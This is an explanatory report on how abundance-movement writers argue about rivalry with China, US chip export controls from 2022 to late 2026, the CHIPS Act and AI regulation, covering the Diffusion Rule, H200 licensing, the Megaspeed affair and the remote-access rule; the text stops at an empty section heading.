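# How abundance writers argue about China, chip export controls and AI safety rules

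## The writers, the terms and the chip rules

Abundance is the view that many American problems come from shortages of housing, energy, infrastructure and invention, and that rules and procedures are a main cause of those shortages. The journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson popularized it in 2025 with their book *Abundance*, and the name is now used by a loose movement of writers, think tanks and politicians, with no central body to settle its positions. Its writers began with domestic subjects such as zoning, power lines and railways. Artificial intelligence has since drawn them into foreign policy, because the United States and China both treat the technology as a source of national power and because American companies design most of the best chips for it. They disagree about whether the rivalry with China is a reason to build faster, whether Washington should keep advanced chips from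 Chinese companies, and how far the government should regulate AI companies at home.

### What abundance means and who speaks for it

Lindsey (2025), in *The prehistory, present, and future of abundance, with Steve Teles*, discussed the origins of the abundance view with Teles, a political scientist and his colleague at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Both thought that its parts had been around for years. In Lindsey's account, the novelty was treating housing, infrastructure, transmission lines, paperwork and state capacity (a government's ability to carry out its decisions) as one problem.

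Lindsey's history of that problem starts with the New Deal, when public servants had wide powers to build dams and highways and few people could challenge them. Such powers also let Robert Moses, the New York planner, build roads through neighborhoods over residents' objections. Reformers in the 1960s and 1970s responded by giving citizens and courts more ways to challenge decisions, and abundance writers think this correction went too far. Their standard example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Teles observes that the law would obstruct a socialist government's building program just as it would anyone else's.

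Teles describes abundance as a second axis of politics that cuts across left and right. People along it all want material plenty but disagree about how to get it. Klein and Thompson are on the center-left. Further left are people who want central planning like postwar France's, with nuclear plants and fast trains. On the right he places Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, and he calls a right-wing version that would also strengthen the state so it can do big things "dark abundance". Teles thinks all these groups want to remove constraints from the state, whereas the older quarrel between left and right was about removing them from the market.

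That distinction matters a lot for AI. A rule that requires a company to test a model before release constrains the market, but the definition of abundance does not settle whether to oppose it. One abundance writer could see another procedure that slows invention, while another could see a testing agency with expert staff and short deadlines as the kind of capable government the movement has been asking for.

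The label is loose, so in this report an abundance writer is someone who argues for the view under that name or works for a body that does. Anyone else who joins the argument is an outside commentator, even if their views are similar. For example, Lindsey mentions the investor Marc Andreessen's essay *It's Time to Build* as an expression of the same frustration with stagnation, but sharing that frustration doesn't make someone an abundance writer.

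Klein, a columnist at The New York Times, and Thompson, who was a staff writer at The Atlantic for many years, count as abundance writers because they wrote the book. Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, and Noah Smith, an economist by training who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, have both argued for an abundance agenda by name. The Niskanen Center also counts, as an organization. Lindsey quotes The Atlantic's description of it as "the closest thing to an institutional home for the abundance agenda", and the center claims that many of the book's policy ideas took shape there. It has an interest in making that claim, but few people in the field would dispute it.

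The other two organizations are harder to classify. The Argument is a liberal online magazine that the journalist Jerusalem Demsas founded in 2025. It regularly covers abundance, but it has many contributors, so an article in it is evidence of its author's views, not necessarily of a shared position. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on permitting, science funding, immigration and AI, is the loosest fit because it usually calls its cause "progress" rather than "abundance". But its aims overlap enough with those of the abundance writers that leaving it out would make this report misleading, especially on chips.

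### Compute, frontier models and two kinds of license

Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, using very large amounts of data. Running the model means using the finished weights to answer requests. Both take specialized chips, most of which are designed by the American company Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Three Nvidia products recur in the policy debate. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H200 is much stronger than the H20 but older than Blackwell, the newer generation that the US government withholds from China.

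American export rules measure a chip's power by total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations the chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which most comparisons use as their unit, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. TPP does not include memory, so the H200 has the same TPP as the H100, although its larger and faster memory makes it better for many tasks.

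Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because the term is relative, it is awkward to use in a regulation, which needs a fixed threshold. A January 2025 rule on the export of model weights set one such threshold. It covered models that were trained with 10²⁶ or more operations and whose developers keep the weights private, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). A fixed threshold like this soon becomes outdated because, as compute gets cheaper, more models cross it, including many that are no longer near the frontier.

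In these debates, the word "license" can mean two different permissions. An export license is government permission to send a particular shipment abroad, and the United States has issued them for decades. A developer license would be government permission to train or release a model, which remains only a proposal there for frontier AI. A writer can consistently support strict export licensing and oppose developer licensing, because export licensing restrains foreign buyers while developer licensing restrains American companies.

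Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous capabilities or behavior before its release. A company may do this voluntarily or because a law requires it. Even when the law requires testing, officials may not have the power to forbid the release.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls. Under a presumption of denial, BIS rejects a license application unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its facts. Switching between these standards can open or close a market without any change to the list of controlled chips, and this has happened more than once since 2022. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies and other bodies that need a license even for goods that others can buy freely.

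### The controls from October 2022 to mid-2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. It later said that these controls, and the rules that reinforced them, were meant to restrict China's ability both to purchase advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". The controls covered finished chips as well as the machines and know-how used to make them.

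The 2022 limit on chips combined processing power with the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power but slowed the connection. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route with the rules announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. The new limits dropped connection speed and used total processing performance and the density of processing power on the chip. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under them. BIS announced another round in December 2024, aimed mostly at chip manufacturing. It wrote in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) that the goal was to "further impair" China's capability to produce advanced chips for weapons and AI.

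Earlier rules had concentrated on China and a limited set of other destinations. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 13 January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, extended licensing to the whole world. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Buyers in 18 allied countries could import advanced chips without limit. BIS would presume denial for Macau and 23 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. Every other country received a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Governments that made security commitments to Washington could receive up to twice that amount.

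According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), an exemption for small buyers let a single recipient take up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Large cloud companies could apply for a standing authorization to build data centers abroad if they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. The rule also contained the control on model weights, with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which never took practical effect.

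The same administration had meanwhile tightened the controls on China itself. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20 under its existing terms, with no grace period for stock or pending orders. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory, Observer reported in *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025), and Huang said the chip had no other buyers. In July the administration reversed the policy. Nvidia said the government had assured it of export licenses and that it hoped to resume deliveries soon, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Greek news site Liberal.gr in *Ο CEO της Nvidia πούλησε μετοχές άνω των $50 εκατ*.

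The larger reversal came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the decision into regulation in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved license applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use, and an independent laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves the United States.

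More is known about how many chips BIS then approved for export than about how many were delivered. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published approval figures in November 2026, which the Associated Press reported in *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications. The total covers both Nvidia's H200 and a roughly comparable AMD chip. The two companies had asked for more than 3.4 million, so BIS granted about a quarter. Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. The Defense Department has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military.

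Approval did not guarantee a sale, so the figure of 879,868 is an upper bound on what could have reached Chinese buyers under those approvals by mid-2026. The real number was probably far lower, but nobody outside the companies and the government can say by how much. Nvidia called its shipments under the program "limited" without giving a number, and said that the licensing process had taken more than half a year. On its earnings call of 17 November 2026, it said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026).

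### Rented chips and the Megaspeed affair

All of these rules covered the movement of hardware, but a company can get compute without owning chips. It can use remote access, which means renting time on chips in someone else's data center, possibly in another country. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the growth of this business. As the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced chips, well out of proportion to the size of their economies. Many of the new data centers there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

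Most companies took this to be legal, with good reason. BIS had written in earlier guidance that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), because the provider ships nothing to the user. The law firm WilmerHale quotes this guidance in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and notes that BIS had backed a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently on the premise that it did not yet have it. The House passed such a bill, but the Senate had not acted on it by November 2026.

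The case of Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, made the practice notorious. Megaspeed supplies computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to an Associated Press story in The Korea Times, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). It is also suspected of something more serious, diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China itself. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal inquiry. Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

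The New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive (the two are not related), and that US intelligence agencies suspect her of spying for China. Beijing denies the spying allegation. Jensen Huang apologized to employees for being unfaithful to his wife, but neither he nor the company named anyone, according to The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*. He resigned on 12 November 2026. The board reinstated him eleven days later, after hearing from senior US officials, and said it saw no national security risk in his return, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Trump had called for the reinstatement and took credit for it. Nvidia's internal inquiry and several congressional investigations continue. No public evidence so far establishes that Megaspeed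 diverted chips, or that Jensen Huang knew of any diversion.

### The rule of November 16, 2026

Four days after the resignation, BIS released an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". An interim final rule takes effect without waiting for comments. This one took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027. BIS described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own rule. WilmerHale reads the phrase as a sign of the split within the government over whether to issue the rule at all.

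Its central provision is a new control on data centers, which The National Law Review described in *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A supplier needs an export license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

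The threshold of 12,000,000 is equivalent to about 760 H100s, each rated at 15,800. The Vanguard USA (2026) relays TechCrunch's rounded figure of 750 H100s or H200s. That is a small number by the standards of frontier AI. If 750 H100s worked on 16-bit numbers at 40 percent of their peak speed, a reasonable rate for a training run, they would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would need more than ten years to reach the Diffusion Rule's cutoff of 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company that stays under the threshold can still rent enough chips to run finished models for customers or to train modest ones, but not enough to train a frontier model in any useful time.

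Splitting the work among several sites does not avoid the threshold, because BIS counts linked data centers as one. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) points out that the control also covers a customer from an unrestricted country who is training models for a Chinese company. A supplier must collect evidence of how the data center checks its customers, and if the data center cannot or will not provide it, BIS will presume that the supplier knew. The control also applies to chips already in place. Operators that were serving such customers above the threshold before publication have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. The one exception is computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users.

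BIS reviews applications under this control case by case, so the rule is a licensing requirement, not a ban. It still seems inconsistent with the H200 approvals. If each chip counts as one H100, the chips BIS had cleared for direct sale by May 2026 amount to more than 1,100 times the new threshold. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that with remote access curtailed, the proper restrictions were in place and sales of older chips to China needed no further limits.

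The most contestable part of the new rule is BIS's claim that its 2023 rule, which restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, already covered a data center if such an entity remotely used more than half of its total compute. Holland & Knight report that BIS advises companies that read the earlier rule more narrowly to disclose their violations voluntarily. A company that BIS penalized for conduct before November 2026 would have a respectable defense, based on the agency's previous guidance and its support for a bill that would have been unnecessary if the 2023 rule already covered such data centers.

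A second provision now requires a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees in those countries "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". No license is needed if the final recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the parties report each month on what was shipped where. Microsoft or Google can therefore keep equipping a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Holland & Knight also lists a separate license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. As the law firms describe it, the control on remote access has no equivalent exemption for American firms, so an American-owned data center still can't rent unlimited compute to Chinese customers.

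A week after releasing the rule, BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List. The Korea Times, in *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), reported complaints from Congress about the delay. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not assert that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny noted in *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

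Experts disagree about how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, argued that it would have essentially no effect, because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and BIS had left out Footnote 4, the designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, answered that a separate worldwide rule already puts advanced AI chips under US jurisdiction wherever they are made. BIS expressly kept that rule in November. If Tom's Hardware is right, the listing still makes a difference, because Megaspeed's applications now face a presumption of denial instead of the case-by-case review they would have received under the country requirement alone.

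China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the remote-access rule and threatened countermeasures, CNA reported in *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The same week, Trump suggested that Washington might allow Blackwell sales to Chinese buyers within two or three years, once newer chips have surpassed Blackwell. Holland & Knight's 1 December account describes the rule as BIS issued it.

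The November rule also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after the administration had stopped treating it as in effect. This removed the three groups of countries, the allocations, the special authorizations for data centers and the control on model weights. American export law still covers the chips that train a frontier model, and now covers renting those chips, but it no longer has the dedicated license requirement for trained models that BIS wrote in January 2025.

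## Rivalry with China as a reason to build faster

Washington uses export controls to try to slow China down. Abundance writers also cite the rivalry as a reason for the United States to build faster. They broadly argue that China builds railways, factories and power plants faster than the United States, and that the United States will lose ground as a result because national strength depends on being able to build. They blame American rules for much of the delay and want those rules changed.

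Few people dispute that China builds faster. It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from rules, and whether rivalry with China is a good basis for deciding which rules to remove.

### China in *Abundance*

Jordan Schneider raised some of this with Klein and Thompson on his podcast ChinaTalk in May 2025. Dan Wang, who studies Chinese technology at the Hoover Institution, was also a guest. Schneider quoted the columnist Thomas Friedman, who had said he uses China as his "permanent Sputnik", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Schneider thought China played the same role in *Abundance*, and asked what gets lost when writers use a country as a rhetorical device.

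Klein conceded that he doesn't understand China, which is one reason the book has so little about it, but he does understand its influence on American politics. Since at least the 2010s he had noticed a feeling in Washington that "they can build and we can't", and he thought this feeling had made it possible to pass bills that would otherwise have split the parties.

Thompson uses the term "Thucydides stimulus" for the way a new rival can inspire a dominant power to think differently. The term plays on the "Thucydides trap", the idea that a rising power unsettles the dominant one and may draw it into war. The stimulus can come from fear, as when Sputnik prompted changes in American policy in the 1950s and 1960s. It can also come from curiosity, which is how Thompson described his own interest in China. He wants to know how the Chinese build trains so quickly and fit bike paths so well into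 their surroundings. The two motives can lead to different policies, because curiosity allows a country to copy selectively, while a frightened government may feel it has to match its rival in everything.

Klein made a stronger claim, that the return of industrial policy (government support for chosen industries) in America is "100% about China". This is exaggerated but mostly true. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Chips Act Lore + a Department of Competitiveness* recalled that supporters of chip subsidies were reacting to thirty years of incentives in Taiwan and South Korea as well as China. The pandemic mattered too. Klein and Thompson (2025), in *Abundance*, describe Biden's economists wanting more chips so that companies could make more cars and computers. But Washington worries about relying on Taiwan's factories largely because Beijing claims the island, so several of these other reasons also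 involve China.

He also told Schneider that competition with China motivated a big portion of the book, "as we say at the end". This is easy to miss at the start of the book. Klein and Thompson's stated thesis is that Americans need to build and invent more of what they need. None of the five chapters is about China, and in the first eleven pages they mention it only once, as a supplier of critical goods that might be cut off in a conflict.

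Later in *Abundance*, Klein and Thompson write about American fears that China has "learned what we've forgotten" (quoted in Sarzin's 2025 review, also titled *Abundance*). They fault both parties for complacency about what China's rise meant for American workers, and they also describe a blindness to what "America was losing the capacity to do". They say Donald Trump saw Chinese manufacturing as an indictment of the American spirit, and Joe Biden then accepted many of his premises. In *The Abundance Debate We're Not Having*, the political scientist Henry Farrell observes that the book begins and ends with the question "Can we solve our problems with supply?" Rivalry with China was one of Klein and Thompson's motives, and it helps them persuade readers who don't care about rents in San Francisco, but their explanation of why those rents are high doesn't depend on it.

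### Yglesias's case for a bigger country

Yglesias (2022) ties growth to the rivalry much more tightly. Writing in *One Billion Americans* nineteen days after the first broad chip controls, he thought the controls were reasonable in themselves but was alarmed that they might be America's whole strategy.

He argued that no Chinese leader, however friendly, could accept the United States greatly slowing China's economic growth. If Washington's only plan is to hold China back, in his view, a dangerous conflict is inevitable. The controls could fail because Chinese buyers would find ways around them. Or they could seem to be working, which would give Xi Jinping a motive to do something rash before they took full effect. Meanwhile, they could undermine cooperation on pandemics or other shared dangers, since Beijing would see even a sincere American proposal as part of the effort to hold China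 back.

Yglesias wanted America to stay ahead in a way that "doesn't rely on kneecapping China". He proposed offsetting China's larger population by increasing America's, as he had already argued in his book *One Billion Americans*.

This version doesn't depend on how fast China builds. It also gives housing a clear place in the rivalry, because a country with a billion people would need about three times as many homes. Its weakness is that tripling a population takes generations, even with very generous policies, while the export controls began to have an effect within months. A larger population doesn't guarantee a stronger economy either, as India shows. Still, Yglesias saw early on that restricting a rival and outgrowing it are different strategies, and that Beijing has much less reason to treat the second as an attack.

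### Engineers and lawyers

Wang made the most widely discussed comparison of the two countries in *Breakneck*, which came out a few months after the ChinaTalk conversation. He calls China an engineering state and America a lawyerly society. In The Free Press, Wang (2025) complained that the United States can barely finish a subway extension. He is an outside commentator here, although readers often pair his book with Klein and Thompson's.

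Wang sees faults in both engineers and lawyers. As Angry Bear's *Book Review* (2026) summarizes him, lawyers can stop progress on behalf of minorities or lobbyists, while engineers can roll over vulnerable people. He thinks each country would do better if it borrowed some of the other's habits. The same approach to government that produced China's infrastructure also produced the one-child policy, and the IMF's *How China Builds* (2026) notes that Wang contrasts American protection of individual rights with Beijing's view of citizens in the aggregate. On ChinaTalk, Wang praised Shanghai for completing around 500 parks, but also said that China is getting better and worse at the same time.

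*Breakneck* is awkward support for anyone who wants only China's speed. Some of that speed comes from skilled workers and long practice, which other countries can imitate, but some comes from officials who can ignore objections, which the abundance writers don't want.

*China vs America*, from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, adds that Wang's focus on lawyers leaves out Wall Street, which also absorbs many of America's brightest people. It argues that law and finance together make American companies averse to risk but spare the country China's habit of over-investing. It also calls comparisons of the two "inevitably tendentious". The countries differ in almost everything, so it is very hard to tell how much of the gap is due to lawyers.

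### The CHIPS Act and its conditions

Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. It provided $52 billion, including $39 billion for manufacturing, according to The American Prospect's *Chips on the Table* (2025). It also came with a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chipmaking. The American share of world chip production had fallen from around 40 percent to around 10 percent over a few decades, and to zero for the most advanced chips. The argument from rivalry should work here if it works anywhere, because leaders in both parties wanted the factories (known as fabs) for national security.

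The Commerce Department published its terms for applicants in February 2023. Companies had to explain how they would find and train workers, including women and people from disadvantaged groups. They also had to say how they would limit environmental damage and invest in the surrounding community. Those seeking large awards needed a child care plan. According to a document on file with the Oregon Legislature, the requirements for that plan included prices affordable to low- and medium-income households and extended hours where workers needed them.

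Klein attacked these terms in a column that year. He used the phrase "everything-bagel liberalism", after the bagel with every topping, for liberals' habit of adding worthy goals to a project until it can no longer do its main job. Noahpinion's *Industrial policy doesn't have to succeed right away* quotes his complaint that the high cost of building fabs "has become a national security liability" and that the guidelines showed no serious effort to lower it. Reason quotes him as saying that the danger lay in the accumulation of conditions, and he did not claim that any one of them would make the program fail.

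Other abundance writers agreed. According to Washington Monthly's *In Defense of Everything Bagel Liberalism* (2025), Yglesias wrote that if chipmaking is an important national goal, the administration should "act like it's important" and put it ahead of other causes. Smith criticized the "laundry list" habit of putting every goal into every project. Klein and Thompson returned to the example in their book, and Gasarch lists it under "trade off denial" in *Notes on Abundance*.

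In this example, the case for putting the factories ahead of child care depends on the rivalry with China. There is no obvious reason to rank ordinary economic development above child care, but there is one if the factories protect the country against losing access to Taiwan.

Washington Monthly published the fullest defense of the conditions. It argued mainly that many of them required things the companies needed anyway. A shortage of skilled workers helped delay TSMC's first Arizona fab in 2023. The memory-chip maker Micron was already building a daycare center across the street from its Idaho headquarters. A typical fab uses as much water each day as about 30,000 households, so a company building one needs a plan for water. The magazine also pointed out that Klein and Thompson left out a condition they would have liked, which Klein had reported on. The administration favored applicants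 whose state and local governments had promised faster permits.

One objection is that companies that need child care will provide it without being told. Washington Monthly replied that the conditions were due diligence, a way to check that applicants had thought about problems that could waste public money. This is a good reason to ask for a plan, but a weaker reason to specify its contents.

The magazine's other argument was political. In 2018, after secret negotiations, New York offered Amazon $3 billion in incentives for a new headquarters in Queens and required few public benefits in return. Residents and elected officials objected, and Amazon withdrew in February 2019. When the state later created a $10 billion fund for chipmakers, it required jobs, lower emissions and prevailing wages, and Micron announced a $100 billion investment. The contrast suggests that such conditions may make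 subsidies easier to accept, but the projects also differed in other ways. Micron stood to receive federal subsidies and was building upstate, where it wanted the water, while Amazon's plan would have displaced new apartments in one of the country's most expensive housing markets.

### What slowed the deals and what has been built

The people who ran the program gave their own account in December 2025, in Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?* They were judging their own work, so their account warrants some caution. But Mike Schmidt, the program's director, said he was sympathetic to the broader critique, and Lawfare lists him as a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Progress.

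Schmidt said he spent hundreds of hours negotiating with the companies, perhaps thirty minutes of it on child care. Applicants had to reach a minimum in each of six categories. Beyond that, officials used their judgment rather than a points system, and gave the most weight to economic and national security. They could still make a deal with a company vital to security even if its child-care plan was thin.

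The longest part of the preliminary talks was about how much money companies would get, when, and in return for which milestones. The leading-edge companies asked for about $75 billion in total and got about $25 billion. Next came the contracts, especially who would bear the risk if something went wrong. TSMC and the other companies disliked how much discretion American officials wanted to keep over a ten-year agreement. When Schmidt asked TSMC's lawyer how this compared with Japan, the lawyer said there was no contract with Japan. The company sent evidence of its investment and the government paid, the lawyer said. Schmidt remembered the contrast, though he thought this account probably understated the complexity of the Japanese system.

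Two older laws caused more trouble than the new conditions did. The Davis-Bacon Act of 1931 requires contractors on federally funded construction to pay local prevailing wages. CHIPS officials had encouraged companies to start building before their awards came through, so a company that took money for a half-built fab had to check what it had already paid everyone. That could mean tracking down 20,000 workers who had left the site. The other law was the National Environmental Policy Act. A lawsuit under it could have left a judge to decide what happened to a project, but Congress exempted most of the projects first.

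Klein was therefore wrong, at least about delay, in blaming the added requirements that drew the most ridicule. He was closer to right about the larger problem. Schmidt ran into trouble with accumulated legal terms and with institutions outside his department that could hold up a deal. Abundance writers make roughly the same complaint about American government in general. In ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026), Schmidt advised any team doing this again to list all the contract terms the government might want and cut 25 to 50 percent of them at the start.

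The office still awarded $34 billion in less than two and a half years, starting with no staff. Companies have announced more than $600 billion of investment in American chipmaking. All five companies that can make leading-edge chips are expanding in the United States, and TSMC is making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona, the first leading-edge production in the country in a decade. By the first quarter of 2026, construction was under way on what Schneider called the biggest semiconductor buildout in memory.

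Todd Fisher, the program's chief investment officer, expects the United States to make about 20 percent of the world's leading-edge logic chips by the end of the decade. Much of the capacity behind that forecast has been announced but not yet built.

It is also hard to say how much of the boom the program caused. Schmidt told ChinaTalk that once demand for AI took off, companies were going to build many fabs somewhere, and the subsidies helped decide where. He said the tax credit mattered a lot, and that it also helped somewhat that the biggest customers for advanced chips are American. The results rule out the prediction that the conditions would doom the program, but they can't show what a program with fewer conditions would have achieved, because a company may well accept conditions it dislikes in exchange for several billion dollars.

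### What a rival's speed can show

The countries that outbuilt America in leading-edge chips were Taiwan and South Korea. Both are democracies, which helps the abundance writers in one way, since a country evidently doesn't need one-party rule to build fabs quickly.

Chip manufacturing gives abundance writers weaker support for the claim that American rules are to blame for high building costs. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan Khan About CHIPS*, two former CHIPS officials explained why a chip factory, or fab, costs more in the United States. Equipment makes up 60 to 70 percent of the cost of a new fab and is the same everywhere. Much of the gap comes from higher wages, distant suppliers and skills that had declined over three decades. A fab in Taiwan can get a specialized plumber at three in the morning, while one in Arizona may have to wait as the idle line loses money.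 Construction also takes longer, which adds to the cost. Khan said that companies such as TSMC were building their later fabs faster because they had trained their workers and were copying a building they had already built. That improvement seems to have come from practice and didn't require a change in the law.

Even where a rule does cause delay, China's speed can motivate a review of the rule but doesn't show whether Congress should repeal it. Wang asked Thompson on ChinaTalk why abundance liberals didn't simply go back to the New Deal. Thompson replied that the backlash against the New Deal's builders had been partly justified, because the environmental laws it produced made the air and water cleaner. He wants to reform those laws so that they stop blocking clean energy while still protecting people and nature. That requires examining what each law prevents and what its drawbacks are.

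Rivalry with China also doesn't determine what to build first. The Lowy Institute says America is ahead on AI but running out of electricity for its data centers. This is a good reason to approve power lines faster, but the same lines could supply homes, electric cars or an aluminum smelter, so giving data centers priority requires a further argument. Someone who expects AI to decide the balance of power will put data centers first. Yglesias's argument supports housing at least as strongly as data centers.

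Competing with China sometimes conflicts with the goal of abundance. Cheap Chinese solar panels help America get plenty of clean energy, but they threaten its position in manufacturing. Klein asked on ChinaTalk whether it was so bad for the world if China made lots of panels and electric cars. He wasn't sure that Biden's restrictions on them were wrong, but he wanted to hear the case against the restrictions argued in public. He was also interested in Friedman's suggestion that America treat Chinese manufacturers as it treated Japanese carmakers in the 1980s, by inviting them into joint ventures and learning their methods. Many people in Washington share the fear of falling behind but conclude that the two economies should separate.

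Klein, who also had doubts about the AI race, gave the sharpest warning about where this thinking can lead. He said the American right, besides fearing China and wanting to beat it, has come to envy it and want to be more like it, and so overlooks what America already does well. His example was the dollar, whose dominance in world finance gives Washington enormous leverage. Many on the right now see that dominance as a weakness that hollowed out American industry, and Klein thought policymakers looked ready to "set fire to what we are doing well" to get factories back. Klein himself supports the CHIPS Act and wants some of those factories.

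## The case for keeping advanced chips from China

Noah Smith supports export controls in large part because he doubts that the United States could match China's industrial output, even if it removed many of the rules that slow its builders. His case for the controls is probably the fullest that any abundance writer has made, and it is mainly about preventing a war.

### Smith's deterrence argument

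Smith wrote *America's chip export controls are working* in January 2026 in response to President Trump's decision to allow sales of the H200. He started from a point he had made in 2024, that the United States probably can't out-manufacture China "even with all the tariffs and industrial policies in the world". In his view, it therefore has to offset China's larger quantity of weapons with better ones. He sees chips as the way to do that, because missiles, drones, satellites and fighter jets all depend on them.

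Smith describes Beijing as menacing Taiwan and Japan, and thinks it hasn't started a war mainly because it might lose, in which case Xi Jinping would lose power and possibly his life. China could outproduce the United States in a long war, but it would be more likely to lose a short, limited one in which American technology proved decisive. So if the United States loses its technological edge, Smith expects Chinese leaders to become much more willing to attack.

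AI is part of that edge. Smith admits that nobody knows exactly how armies will use language models, but suggests that the models might coordinate swarms of drones or hack on a large scale. He thinks that as long as Chinese leaders suspect an American lead in AI could thwart an attack, they have one more reason to put it off. He mostly wants to gain time, because in five or ten years a less aggressive leader might have replaced Xi, an aging China might have less appetite for war, and India might have grown enough to balance it.

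Smith's last premise is that Chinese models are worse than American ones mainly because China is short of compute. Chinese factories can't make enough good chips, in large part because the controls also cover chipmaking machines. H200s would ease the shortage, and Chinese models would catch up. Smith concludes that selling H200s to China makes a third world war "a bit more likely in the next decade".

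This conclusion has to be modest because each step is uncertain. But a war between nuclear powers would be so destructive that even a small increase in its probability could outweigh Nvidia's profits from the sales. The weakest step is the claim that better models make a military stronger. A navy can count its rival's submarines, but Beijing can't easily tell what a better language model would do in the Taiwan Strait, and the model won't deter Chinese generals who think it would do nothing there.

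Smith's first premise is also in tension with his own movement's hopes. A Lawfare podcast described the abundance agenda as "a push to supercharge American production in the defense sector and beyond". If that push succeeded, the United States would depend less on having better technology, and the case for controls would be weaker. Smith could reply that the danger he describes falls within the next decade, which leaves very little time to rebuild an industrial base.

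He also makes a commercial argument, which he calls "Galapagos syndrome". If Chinese AI companies buy only from Chinese chipmakers, the chips may become so specialized for the home market that they sell poorly abroad. China's chip industry would then stay smaller than it could have been, and American and allied chipmakers would keep an advantage that has military uses.

Smith presents this only as a possibility, and it is less convincing than the rest. A reader who had been studying Chinese companies' filings commented on the post that a separate system might be what the Chinese technology company Huawei wants. The reader said Huawei had trained 50,000 engineers in Malaysia and 27,000 in Egypt, which would give its chips a market well beyond China. China's home market is also large enough to support a very big industry without exports.

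### What the Institute for Progress adds

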